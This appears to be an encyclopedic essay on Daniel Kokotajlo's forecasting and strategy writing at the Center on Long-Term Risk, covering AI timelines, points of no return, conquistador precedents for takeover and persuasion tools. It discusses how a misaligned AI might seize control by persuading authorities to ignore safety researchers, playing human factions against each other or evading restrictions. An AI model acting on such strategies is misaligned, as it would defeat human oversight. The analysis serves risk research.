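# Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting and strategy writing at the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020–2022

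## Kokotajlo's role at the Center on Long-Term Risk and his case for short timelines

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecasts the development of artificial intelligence. Between 2020 and 2022 he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group in London, and published essays on LessWrong, a web forum where people worried about AI debate the subject. Some of the essays are about when powerful AI will arrive, and others are about how people could lose control of it. He later worked at OpenAI and then at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and is now better known for that later work.

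The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) describes futures in which a large share of all sentient beings are locked into intense misery. CLR's staff think such a lock-in would most likely involve very powerful AI, so the group focuses on AI. Most of its research is about conflict between AI systems. Two highly competent systems might still fail to reach a bargain, and the threats they then carried out could be worse than anything either side aimed for.

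In Kokotajlo's essays, AI timelines are estimates of when AI of a given level of power will arrive. He usually means transformative AI (TAI), AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast he built on, defines TAI economically, as software that would make gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output, grow ten times as fast. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability, and it is fast or slow depending on how long that takes. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes.

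### His post at CLR

According to his short biography on the forum, Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD for AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and from there to OpenAI. He was one of six people who joined CLR's research team in 2020, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. CLR then had about ten full-time staff.

By the time the Center on Long-Term Risk published its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, Kokotajlo was one of its three research leads. Jesse Clifton ran the group on the causes of conflict, Emery Cooper worked alone, and Kokotajlo worked with a research assistant. Each lead chose their own priorities, so Kokotajlo largely decided what he wrote about.

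CLR's 2022 review is inconsistent about when Kokotajlo left. According to the main text, he went to OpenAI "early in the year", but a footnote lists him as a Lead Researcher at CLR until mid-2022. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* dates his move to OpenAI, as a governance researcher, only to 2022 and adds that he resigned two years later. In a testimonial for CLR, he explained that he left because he was "doing mostly AI forecasting which benefits from being in a lab".

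Some of the writing that readers associate with these years predates Kokotajlo's time at CLR. His essay on how small bands of Spanish conquistadors overpowered American empires dates from February 2020, and CLR does not include it in its list of research for that year.

### The forecast he started from

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long forecast now called Bio Anchors. Its first half gives a probability distribution for how much computing it would take to train a transformative model using only the ideas of 2020. Researchers count this in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, took about 10²³. Cotra based her distribution on comparisons with biology, ranging from the computing one human brain does to the computing all nervous systems did during evolution, and weighted each comparison by how plausible she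 found it. Her median was about 10³⁵ FLOPs, a trillion times as many as GPT-3 took.

The second half of Cotra's model converts FLOPs into dates. In the comments under his *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo summarises her rates from memory. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms contribute about as much again. Companies' growing willingness to spend adds a one-off boost of up to five orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Over thirty years the price halves twelve times, a gain of about 4,000 times, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. Adding the same gain from algorithms and the five orders of magnitude from spending gives a little over twelve, so the world reaches Cotra's median requirement around 2050.

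Kokotajlo thought the report was excellent. When people asked for his timelines, he told them "It's like Ajeya's, except…". He read it several times and began a number of documents listing his disagreements, but found that most of them barely changed the answer. For example, when he adjusted her spreadsheet so that the price of computing kept falling at its old, faster rate, the median moved up only to about 2045. His disagreement about how much probability belongs below 10³⁵ changed the answer a great deal, so he dropped the others and wrote about that one.

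### A trillion times the compute

The essay opens with a fairy tale in which, in 2016, a Compute Fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas as in our world and five years to work on them, but a project that would have used 10²³ FLOPs now uses 10³⁵. Kokotajlo imagines five things they might build.

- OmegaStar is a vastly larger AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft. At the size of a human brain, it trains on all 30,000 or so games in the Steam online store, which uses a tenth of the budget, and then on predicting text, images and video.
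- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters, almost a million times more than GPT-3. Programmers then arrange many calls to it into a "bureaucracy", in which some calls split up a task, others do the parts and others combine the results. (People now call this an agent framework.) They run 50,000 such bureaucracies at a time, keep the best, and repeat for 50,000 generations.
- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra put the cost of doing this faithfully at 10⁴¹ FLOPs, a million times over budget, so the designers cheat. They start from large-brained animals, make big brains cheap to feed, and hand out food for solving puzzles.
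- Skunkworks is automated engineering: very detailed simulations, with a search through a thousand variants of each design for a thousand generations. NASA had already flown antennas that came out of such a search, and a pair of them reached 93% efficiency where the contractor's design managed 38%.
- Neuromorph scans a human brain, simulates it neuron by neuron, and fills in whatever the scan missed at random. One simulated year costs 10²⁵ FLOPs, which leaves room to try 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations.

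Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability that at least one of these, or something else in that world, would turn out to be transformative. He said he would have put it at 99% had he made no allowance for unknowns and other people's judgement. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%.

The gap matters because a higher answer brings the median date forward. If someone answers 80% instead of Cotra's 50%, thirty points of probability have to move from above 10³⁵ to below it. If those points are spread in proportion to the probability already there, every cumulative probability below 10³⁵ grows by a factor of 1.6. Cotra's 30% point becomes 48%, which is nearly the new median. In her spreadsheet that point falls a little after 2040, so the median date moves about ten years earlier. For Kokotajlo's own answer of 90%, the factor is 1.8, and the new median is where she had 28%.

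He considered even this too cautious. Moving probability in proportion leaves a sharp drop at exactly 10³⁵, which nobody has a reason to expect. A smooth curve would already be tapering off by that point, so more of the probability would have to be at lower values. As a rough illustration, spreading 90% evenly over twelve orders of magnitude puts 45% in the first six, while spreading 50% puts only 25% there. The first six mattered most for policy because Kokotajlo was "quite confident" that if six extra orders of magnitude were enough, TAI would come by 2030.

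Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, gave probabilities of 65% for twelve orders of magnitude and 25% for six. Kokotajlo guessed that someone with those estimates would reach 50% at about ten. He entered that figure into an online takeoff model and got a 50% chance of runaway progress by 2033. So even a fairly moderate answer to the question about the fairy leads to dates well before Cotra's.

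The argument from smoothness is reasonable, but it does not determine how much probability belongs at six orders of magnitude. Someone could consistently hold 90% at twelve and 10% at six. Settling the question would require some idea of what people could build with a million times more compute. The essay has no such list, so it makes no separate argument about the most important part of the curve. Kokotajlo later explained that he already felt uneasy about sketching designs for general AI on the internet, and had been careful to aim at twelve orders of magnitude instead of six.

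Readers also asked how the five projects would transform anything. One reader accepted that people could do remarkable things with so much compute, but did not see how an excellent game player or text predictor would change the world. Kokotajlo largely conceded the point. He wrote that he could have argued from scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size, or from AlphaStar's skill at its one game, but the post was already long. He had hoped that critics would attack particular designs and that he could answer them one at a time.

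Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to one of the five, Neuromorph. He asked why, if it would work on a human brain, nobody had done it with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating a day of the worm's life for 100 generations of 100 brains takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which costs roughly $3, yet as far as he knew, no one had produced anything as impressive as a worm. Kokotajlo replied that he rated Neuromorph the least likely of the five, though still above 50%, and that worms are harder to simulate, neuron for neuron, than people. A worm's genes can specify each of its 302 neurons individually, while the human genome is far too small to do this for a human brain, which must therefore rely on general rules and learning. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the simulation would cost $300.

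Neither of them had read the worm literature closely, and they didn't pursue the point further. But Shah's worry extended beyond Neuromorph. He argued that people do not usually design much better artifacts than evolution does, that evolution used an enormous amount of compute to produce the brain, and that copying the result with current technology might well require increasing compute by more than twelve orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo replied that he would reread Cotra's report. He also thought he had already addressed something like this worry.

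### Birds, brains and planes

Kokotajlo's "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI", which the Effective Altruism Foundation dates to January 2021, responds to a common kind of argument that transformative AI must be far off. In these arguments, the brain has some property, such as learning from very little data, that evolution took ages to find and that we do not know how to give to a machine.

Kokotajlo replies that human brains would look just as they do now even if TAI were easy and needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain. Evolution doesn't favor designs that an engineer could follow, and an animal with a limited food supply needs an efficient brain whether or not a wasteful one would also work. A complicated and mysterious brain is therefore about as likely if TAI is near as if it is far, so observing one should barely change anyone's estimate of when TAI will arrive.

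Kokotajlo illustrates his argument with the aeroplane. A sceptic in 1900 could have correctly pointed out that birds flap, soar for hours by means nobody then understood, and steer without crashing, but none of this delayed the invention of flight for long. Engineers needed an engine with enough power for its weight. Kokotajlo guessed this before he had the figures, then asked a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect them. Powered flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for weight. For AI, the corresponding quantities would be the size of the network and the length of its training.

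In his view, arguments from the brain can still work, but they must show both that the property is necessary for TAI and that researchers will not work it out soon after networks reach the size of a brain. He sketched such an argument for data-efficiency, supposing that machines would need decades to match people. One commenter later pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learns games from little experience, as a sign that machines were catching up faster than that.

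The obvious objection is that Kokotajlo picked a favourable case. One commenter rewrote the dialogue for nuclear fusion, with an optimist who also knows the key variables, temperature and pressure, and also expects to work out the details in a few years. No fusion power stations have yet been built. Another commenter noted that flight evolved several times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence evolved only once. Kokotajlo had already granted most of this. He called the aeroplane weak evidence and asked for a proper survey of cases in which people set out to build something that nature already had. Without that survey, the analogy provides little evidence. His point about evidence does not depend on the analogy and seems right. It removes a bad reason for expecting long timelines, but it gives no good reason to expect short ones and does not answer Shah's worry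 about how hard it is to find a design that works at all.

### How the forecast has held up

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra's date has aged badly but that her method has held up rather better. Alexander is not quite a neutral source, since he helped to write *AI 2027*. He relies on a report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast with data from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was nearer 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its use) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

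Cotra had warned that she had studied algorithms less than any other part of her model. Her figure came mainly from a paper on image recognition, an easy problem on which researchers had already made the easiest improvements. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into a 2023 successor to her model, the resulting date was 2030.

If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes almost eleven years to grow by six orders of magnitude. At 10.7-fold a year it takes just under six, so the world has reached about that mark in 2026, four years before the date Kokotajlo was confident of. World economic growth has not sped up tenfold, so forecasters should discard most of the probability they had placed on TAI arriving within those six orders of magnitude, unless its effects are merely delayed. The calculation is crude and, like Cotra's, treats better algorithms as interchangeable with more hardware. But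 it suggests that both she and Kokotajlo underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, and that anyone who agreed with Kokotajlo should have been slightly less confident that six orders of magnitude would be enough.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, finds Alexander too kind and attacks the method itself. It argues that multiplying rough guesses works well when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, as with the number of car dealerships in a country, but fails when the guesser does not understand what drives the quantity. Its main example is the evolutionary comparison, where nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computing but have no evident bearing on how much computing it takes to make a mind. The reply also attributes much of the recent speed-up to models that do more computing when answering, which Cotra had not modelled.

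According to the same reply, Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but replaced its biology-based estimates of the compute required with his own. His forecast therefore avoids the objection about nematodes but is still open to the deeper one, because he based his estimate on his intuitions about five imagined projects.

Kokotajlo still forecasts this way, with better data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original model from his current group, the AI Futures Project, converted a coding milestone into an amount of effective compute. The milestone is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Cotra has also kept revising her forecasts toward faster progress. She made predictions about software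 engineering in January 2026, and about a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she already considered them much too conservative.

### What CLR got out of it

CLR commissioned the research on timelines, as Kokotajlo notes at the end of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. The answer mattered for CLR's spending, because a group that wants to influence TAI should spend its money sooner if TAI is near. Tristan Cook, a colleague, later modeled the best spending schedule for work on AI risk, and in 2022 CLR's grant fund paid for a year of someone else's research on short timelines. Looking back on 2021, CLR's staff wrote that the forecasting work had "increased our own understanding of the topic", but this was only their impression, since they admitted that they had no systematic way of evaluating their research.

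The Center on Long-Term Risk's plans also reflected Kokotajlo's interest in persuasion tools, on which he had published an essay in November 2020. At the end of that year, CLR listed "collective epistemic breakdown", perhaps caused by increasingly powerful persuasion tools, among the new areas its researchers might explore. It planned no systematic effort but left individuals to follow up.

Still, Kokotajlo's best-known posts fit only loosely with the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) focus on suffering. They concern loss of control over AI in general and hardly discuss suffering, so a reader who cared only about human extinction could use them just as well. The Effective Altruism Foundation lists six of them under "Other", apart from the work on cooperation and conflict, and CLR's own list of publications for 2021 omits his story about the years to 2026. The public essays are an incomplete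 record, however, because CLR keeps much of its research unpublished out of concern that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful.

Kokotajlo's 2019 post "The Commitment Races Problem" was closer to the centre's main concern. It describes how agents might rush to bind themselves to a threat or demand before their rivals can, and so blunder into a disastrous conflict. CLR counts the post among its key publications, and in 2022 its conflict group was working on ways to prevent such races.

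His first priority for 2022 was evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) rather than forecasting. ECL is the idea that an agent has reason to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. Roughly, the argument is that the universe may be large enough to contain many agents who think alike but want different things. If one of them decides to give some weight to what the others value, that is evidence that the others, reasoning in the same way, will do the same. Each may then do better by its own values than if all had pursued only their own, even though they never communicate. Taken to its end, the argument implies that an agent should pursue a weighted sum of everybody's values, with little regard to which of them are its own. Most decision theories can accommodate this, but causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes, mostly cannot.

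Kokotajlo wanted to know whether future agents would practise ECL by default. If so, powerful AI systems might already have a reason to avoid the outcomes that others most want to prevent, and the main sources of s-risk could differ from the ones CLR was focusing on. CLR thought the answer might change its priorities and even its approach to community building. Kokotajlo made what his colleagues called significant progress on a model of ECL before he left, but his main document on it, "ECL Big Deal?", was still unpublished at the end of 2022. By then he was at OpenAI and planning a research retreat on ECL for early 2023.

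## How control could be lost before the economy changes

Knowing when transformative AI will arrive is not enough to work out how long people will be able to influence it. Kokotajlo collected eight posts on this subject in a sequence called *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*. Two are about the conquistadors, two are about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the others, and the rest include his pieces on persuasion and on the years to 2026. For readers with time for only two posts, he recommends "The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over" and "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds". Together they argue that people could lose control of AI while economic growth still looks normal. Kokotajlo planned closing posts to tie the sequence together but had not written them by the end of 2021.

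### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before any AI governs anything. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about extinction and climate change, that the time that matters is when people can still act.

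He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), and there is too little time to convince rivals of the danger before they build their own. The outcome is therefore settled even if the conquest takes years. In the second, many weaker systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win a political fight to slow them down. In the third, persuasion tools have left governments and AI companies unable to take the risk seriously. The second example shows that the point of no return need not come before growth speeds up, because AI has already begun to drive a takeoff by then.

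Kokotajlo wrote the post because the subject kept coming up when people asked him about careers. Even if AI takeover is twenty years away, a ten-year training plan would finish too late to help if the point of no return comes in eight. One reader with short timelines concluded that most plans to go to graduate school were a bad idea. Kokotajlo later added that career decisions should also account for other disasters, such as nuclear war and pandemics, which have their own points of no return.

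Another reader objected to the idea that there is a date when it becomes too late. How late you can stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on how strong your net is. Similarly, "too late" for AI depends on what people are able to do, and influence over something so complicated probably declines gradually. The reader thought that a pessimist with short timelines should place most of the loss in the past, for example when OpenAI launched.

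Kokotajlo had already allowed that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago. He replied that he measures it against the influence a particular group has now, so anything lost earlier does not count. This is good enough for career planning, because people only need to know how long their own work could help. But it makes the point of no return hard to forecast, because a government and a small research group could reach theirs at different times, and nobody could check afterwards exactly when either had.

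### Small forces and large empires

If an AI tried to take control, it would start with few resources. Kokotajlo often met people who concluded that it would need godlike powers, because they assumed a conqueror must be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He called one version of this the China argument: China is far more capable than any individual and still can't take over the world, so that level of capability wouldn't be enough for an AI either. Kokotajlo disagreed, and he thought the disagreement mattered for estimates of risk. Carlsmith's report, for instance, gave only a 40% chance of takeover even if a misaligned AI had escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

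Kokotajlo gives his counterexamples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He began his final, successful assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

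Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He seized the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months, murdered him and then ruled through puppets. Spanish control was complete only in 1572, after several rebellions and some fighting among the Spaniards. Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan the capture of the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean, then carried it out between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his opponents had more cannons.

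In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo explains how the conquistadors won without being more powerful than their opponents. He describes conquest as a way of persuading people to obey you. A conqueror can start with a small force, win one fight, gain allies because he now looks like a winner, and use them in the next fight. By the end, Spaniards made up about 1% of Cortés's army.

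Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only somewhat better technology and cunning, even if it is divided and knows very little about the place beforehand. Cortés was defying his superiors, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. An AI might therefore take control without nanobots or other exotic weapons. It might have better software for drones, hacking and propaganda, or it might advise one human faction against the others until it was effectively in charge. Competition between AI systems would not necessarily protect people, since the Europeans kept conquering while they fought each other.

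Matthew Barnett, another writer on the forum, replied that disease was the main reason Europeans were able to conquer the Americas. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir in about 1526, which set off the civil war. Within a few years it had killed between 60% and 90% of the population. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Barnett thought the lesson for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics.

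Kokotajlo answered that plague played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that disease could not explain enough, because an invader facing odds of ten thousand to one would still face a thousand to one after an epidemic removed nine-tenths of an empire's strength. Barnett replied that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so it is much more than ten times weaker. He added that Afonso had taken ports rather than civilisations. Kokotajlo pointed to Malacca, a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. For a while he added the caveat that his conclusion applied "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading three long history books.

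Afonso's conquests are good evidence against the claim that conquest required disease, but weaker evidence that a modest advantage is enough. One reader quoted a historian's view that Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean, and that armies in the Americas were thousands of years behind Eurasian ones in military technology. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the gap, at least in Mexico, where many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth and the Spaniards came close to being wiped out several times. Asked about failed conquistadors, he knew of perhaps six to twelve parties that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, but he did not know how often such attempts had failed elsewhere. The cases show that a conqueror need not be stronger than everyone else combined, but they leave it unclear how large an advantage is enough.

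In a 2019 post, written before he joined CLR, Kokotajlo tried to work out how far ahead one AI project would need to be to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning that it could take over the world if it chose. He assumed a soft takeoff, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that a thirty-year lead over everyone else would have been enough in the industrial era, so a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough in a soft takeoff. A project could build up such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everybody else's. He put the chance that one project would gain a DSA in a soft takeoff at 30% or more. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone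 innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead, which is hard for a project that gets most of its ideas from public research. He still thought a DSA was possible, for example if 30% of the important research happened inside one company, but by then he was more interested in points of no return.

### Why growth might come too late

People who forecast AI often use economic growth to define takeoff. AI Impacts quotes Christiano's definition, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an enormous upheaval. He expects a slow takeoff because he thinks very powerful AI, enough for perhaps 50% growth, will arrive some years before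 incredibly powerful AI.

Some people also use growth to estimate dates. David Roodman's model of world output over the past ten thousand years gives 2047 as the median date for output to become infinite. Kokotajlo calculated when the projected growth would be fast enough to meet Cotra's definition of TAI, and got 2037. Nobody takes the infinity literally, and an Open Philanthropy essay on the model discusses what to make of good models of the past that project an impossible future. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds that a model of this kind may stop predicting explosive growth if researchers estimate it from more recent data.

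In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo also argues that faster growth would be an effect of AI progress, so using it to predict AI is like using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. A point of no return would be an effect of AI progress too, but it could depend on different AI abilities than faster growth does, and each would come some time after the abilities it depends on. He thinks anyone who expects the two to arrive together needs to explain why.

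Kokotajlo suggests several reasons why the point of no return might come first. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to run a whole economy. To replace workers everywhere, AI has to be cheaper than people, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be worth it to a political faction. Speeding up the economy also requires companies to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, which could take longer than seizing power. He later added an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough to get around the rules.

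A misaligned AI might not need to seize power at first. The people trying to stop it would be a small group of researchers, and it would only have to help convince the authorities to keep ignoring them. Many respected people would probably already be saying that the safety measures were fine. Kokotajlo considers helping to persuade the authorities much easier than transforming the world economy. This argument is the most convincing part of his case, but it depends on AI safety remaining a minority concern, because an AI would face much more opposition if governments and the public were already alarmed.

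Barnett, who had disagreed about the conquistadors, supported Kokotajlo here, citing economists' finding that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first because firms have to reorganise before they benefit. Christiano was not persuaded. He told Kokotajlo that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system widely, and growth could rise, before anyone built a substantially better one. They disagreed about the length of a delay, which Kokotajlo's list of possibilities can't settle. It would also be easy to list ways for growth to come first. The essay calls an early point of no return "reasonably likely", but in a later review of it Kokotajlo wrote that it would "probably" come before growth accelerates, without giving a new argument for the stronger claim.

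### A different definition of slow takeoff

Kokotajlo proposed to define slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the first point of no return. The more of these five conditions hold, the slower the takeoff:

- There are warning shots, smaller failures of alignment that people can learn from before a catastrophic one.
- The important AI systems differ from one another and are not all copies of the same trained model.
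- Many more people are very worried about AI risk.
- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world has become strange, with new technologies and important events arriving quickly.

He describes two futures in which this definition and Christiano's lead to opposite conclusions. In one, companies invent valuable AI years before it spreads widely enough to affect world output. There are warning shots, many competing projects and widespread alarm, so takeoff is slow in Kokotajlo's sense. But an AI neutralises its opposition before the economic effects arrive, and growth then goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%, which makes takeoff fast by Christiano's definition.

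In the other scenario, a government and a technology company requisition the country's main computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is bad at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it soon uses persuasion to get past its opponents. The point of no return comes with little warning. But the AI is too expensive to change the economy quickly, and it still has to acquire more computers and get around its restrictions. Economic output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which makes this a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

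The definition matters for Kokotajlo's own forecasts. In a later discussion he put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the ordinary sense, and at about 85% if he had to define it by the doubling times. His five conditions describe what people trying to prevent a disaster would want to know, but they are about how well prepared the world is, and a fast takeoff could in principle meet most of them. They are also hard to measure. Kokotajlo accepted this, and when a reader pointed out that he had not offered a replacement for GDP, he said he did not have a great one in mind.

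### Did Europe conquer first and grow later?

Kokotajlo again used the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He argued that it was already hard by then for anyone outside Europe to change who would dominate the world. Yet the Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and on his chart world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. If AI is like the Industrial Revolution but faster, the equivalent of the conquests could happen before growth visibly accelerates.

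A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The commenter was apparently Christiano, whom Kokotajlo later credited with an objection to this precedent. The commenter cited population estimates, which roughly indicate output in societies where most people live near subsistence.

| Annual population growth | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
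|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

These rates are small by today's standards, but growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in about 500 years. If that rate had lasted from 5000 BC to AD 1000, the population would have doubled twelve times, growing about 4,000-fold. The usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Compared with that slow average, Britain was growing fast even before 1500, and the world's growth rate doubled during the two centuries in which Europe built its empires.

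Kokotajlo answered with figures for world output, which grew at 0.27% a year in the period to 1600, 0.12% to 1650 and 0.40% to 1700. He said an observer could have attributed the earlier growth to recovery and noise, and would first have noticed a change around 1700, after the point of no return. Christiano compared this to American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with observers agreeing only at the end that something had changed. He would not find that surprising, and he wondered whether he and Kokotajlo disagreed about anything. Kokotajlo still expected a bigger gap between growth and the point of no return, but he conceded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence for this than he had thought.

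The concession was right, at least for the period as a whole. Cortés and Afonso won before growth had risen much. Economic historians still disagree about whether north-western Europe pulled ahead of China's richest region around 1700 or only well into the Industrial Revolution. But most of what Kokotajlo counts as the European takeover happened in the two centuries after those victories, while growth was rising. Conquest also brought land, silver and trade, so it may have caused some of the growth.

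### Growth and abilities in 2026

By 2026 AI's abilities had advanced much more than the world economy. Effective compute was up about a millionfold since 2020 and AI had advanced faster than even Cotra's newest forecasts predicted, but world output was still growing far more slowly than 19% a year. GDP also counts the construction of data centres, so some of the growth AI brings comes from building it, whether or not anyone has found a productive use for it yet.

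*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI can improve steadily and hardly affect total output until late. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of the economy and its part quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is then about 3%, 4%, 7%, 19%, 58% and 142% in successive years. No complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. If the AI part only triples each year, the takeoff is slow by that definition, even though growth looks much the same for the first few years. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that AI's abilities can be well ahead of their economic effects. It also counts against an argument he was answering in 2020, that powerful AI must be more than five years away if AI has not yet visibly raised growth.

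Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore does little to decide between Kokotajlo and Christiano. Both expected a period in which AI improved and world output barely responded, as would someone who doubted that AI would ever transform the economy. To decide between the two forecasters' views, one would need to see whether growth climbs toward 19% while people can still change how AI develops. That is hard to observe because people might pass Kokotajlo's point of no return without noticing.

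## Persuasion tools as a danger before general AI

One of Kokotajlo's routes to an early point of no return, the one through persuasion tools, needs no AI that seeks power, or even one with general abilities. He describes it in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which has the subtitle "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything people can.)

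The main claim is much more modest than the subtitle. Kokotajlo labels the post speculation and says at the start that he doesn't expect AI propaganda to drive the world insane. He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually, and somewhat faster than the defences against them. This would worsen collective epistemology to a limited extent, meaning that societies and communities would become less able to find out what is true and act on it. Even that would matter, he argues, because people who are worse at noticing and solving problems in general will also be worse at AI safety, and perhaps more prone to war and revolution. He thinks it would be almost as bad if the decline happened only among people who work on AI risk, or those they hope to influence.

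Kokotajlo gave a 5% probability that the problem of persuasion tools is more important than AI alignment, and wanted someone to study it more thoroughly than he had. He doubted that his readers could do much to prevent it, but thought they could at least choose policies that would still work if public reasoning had worsened by the time AI was powerful.

### The tools and their advantage over defences

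Kokotajlo defines a persuasion tool as any technology that makes it easier to change what people believe or want, whether or not the belief is true. Among the six kinds he describes, analyzers extend the audience research that campaigns and advertisers already do, such as testing two versions of a message and keeping the one that works better. Feeders are the algorithms that choose what people read, including search engines. A chatbot could become popular by being good company, and its owner could then retrain it to promote a government or an ideology. A coach reads the conversation so far and advises the human persuader instead of talking to the target. In 2021 Kokotajlo added a real example, a *New York Times* tool for talking people into getting vaccinated.

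The other two are more exotic. Drugs might make people slightly more suggestible, enough to help a coach or a chatbot. The "Imperius Curse", named after a spell in *Harry Potter*, is an input that makes its target agree to a request or even switch sides. Kokotajlo presumes it wouldn't work on people, but it might work on AI systems, because an attacker who stole a copy of one could keep trying inputs until one worked.

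*Persuasion Tools* gives ten reasons, of varying strength, why the tools might improve faster than the defences against them. One of the better ones is that persuasion doesn't require general AI. Most of the tools already existed in weak form in 2020 and could improve separately. Language models had also made it easy to estimate someone's ideology from their writing, so a developer could train a system to change it. And the tools can learn faster than older propagandists, who had to rely on slow, noisy signals while the public learned to recognise their methods.

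Together, these reasons describe a feedback loop in which a system tries an argument, measures the change in belief and adjusts. Kokotajlo imagines a tool that has learned from millions of conversations how to fluster a particular type of person with questions about machine consciousness, then sympathise and change the subject. A week later, half of those people go along with an argument for machine rights, compared with the usual 10%.

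Kokotajlo's historical reasons are weaker. The printing press may have helped cause Europe's religious wars, and radio may have helped twentieth-century totalitarian movements, but these cases show only that the balance between persuasion tools and defences against them can shift. He also thought that collective epistemology had worsened over the previous decade, despite Wikipedia and search engines, but he offered no measurements. When a reader asked what defences he had in mind, he mentioned debate, Wikipedia and the internet's searchable record of past conversations. He described the tools in detail, but not the defences.

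### Would there be fewer ideologies?

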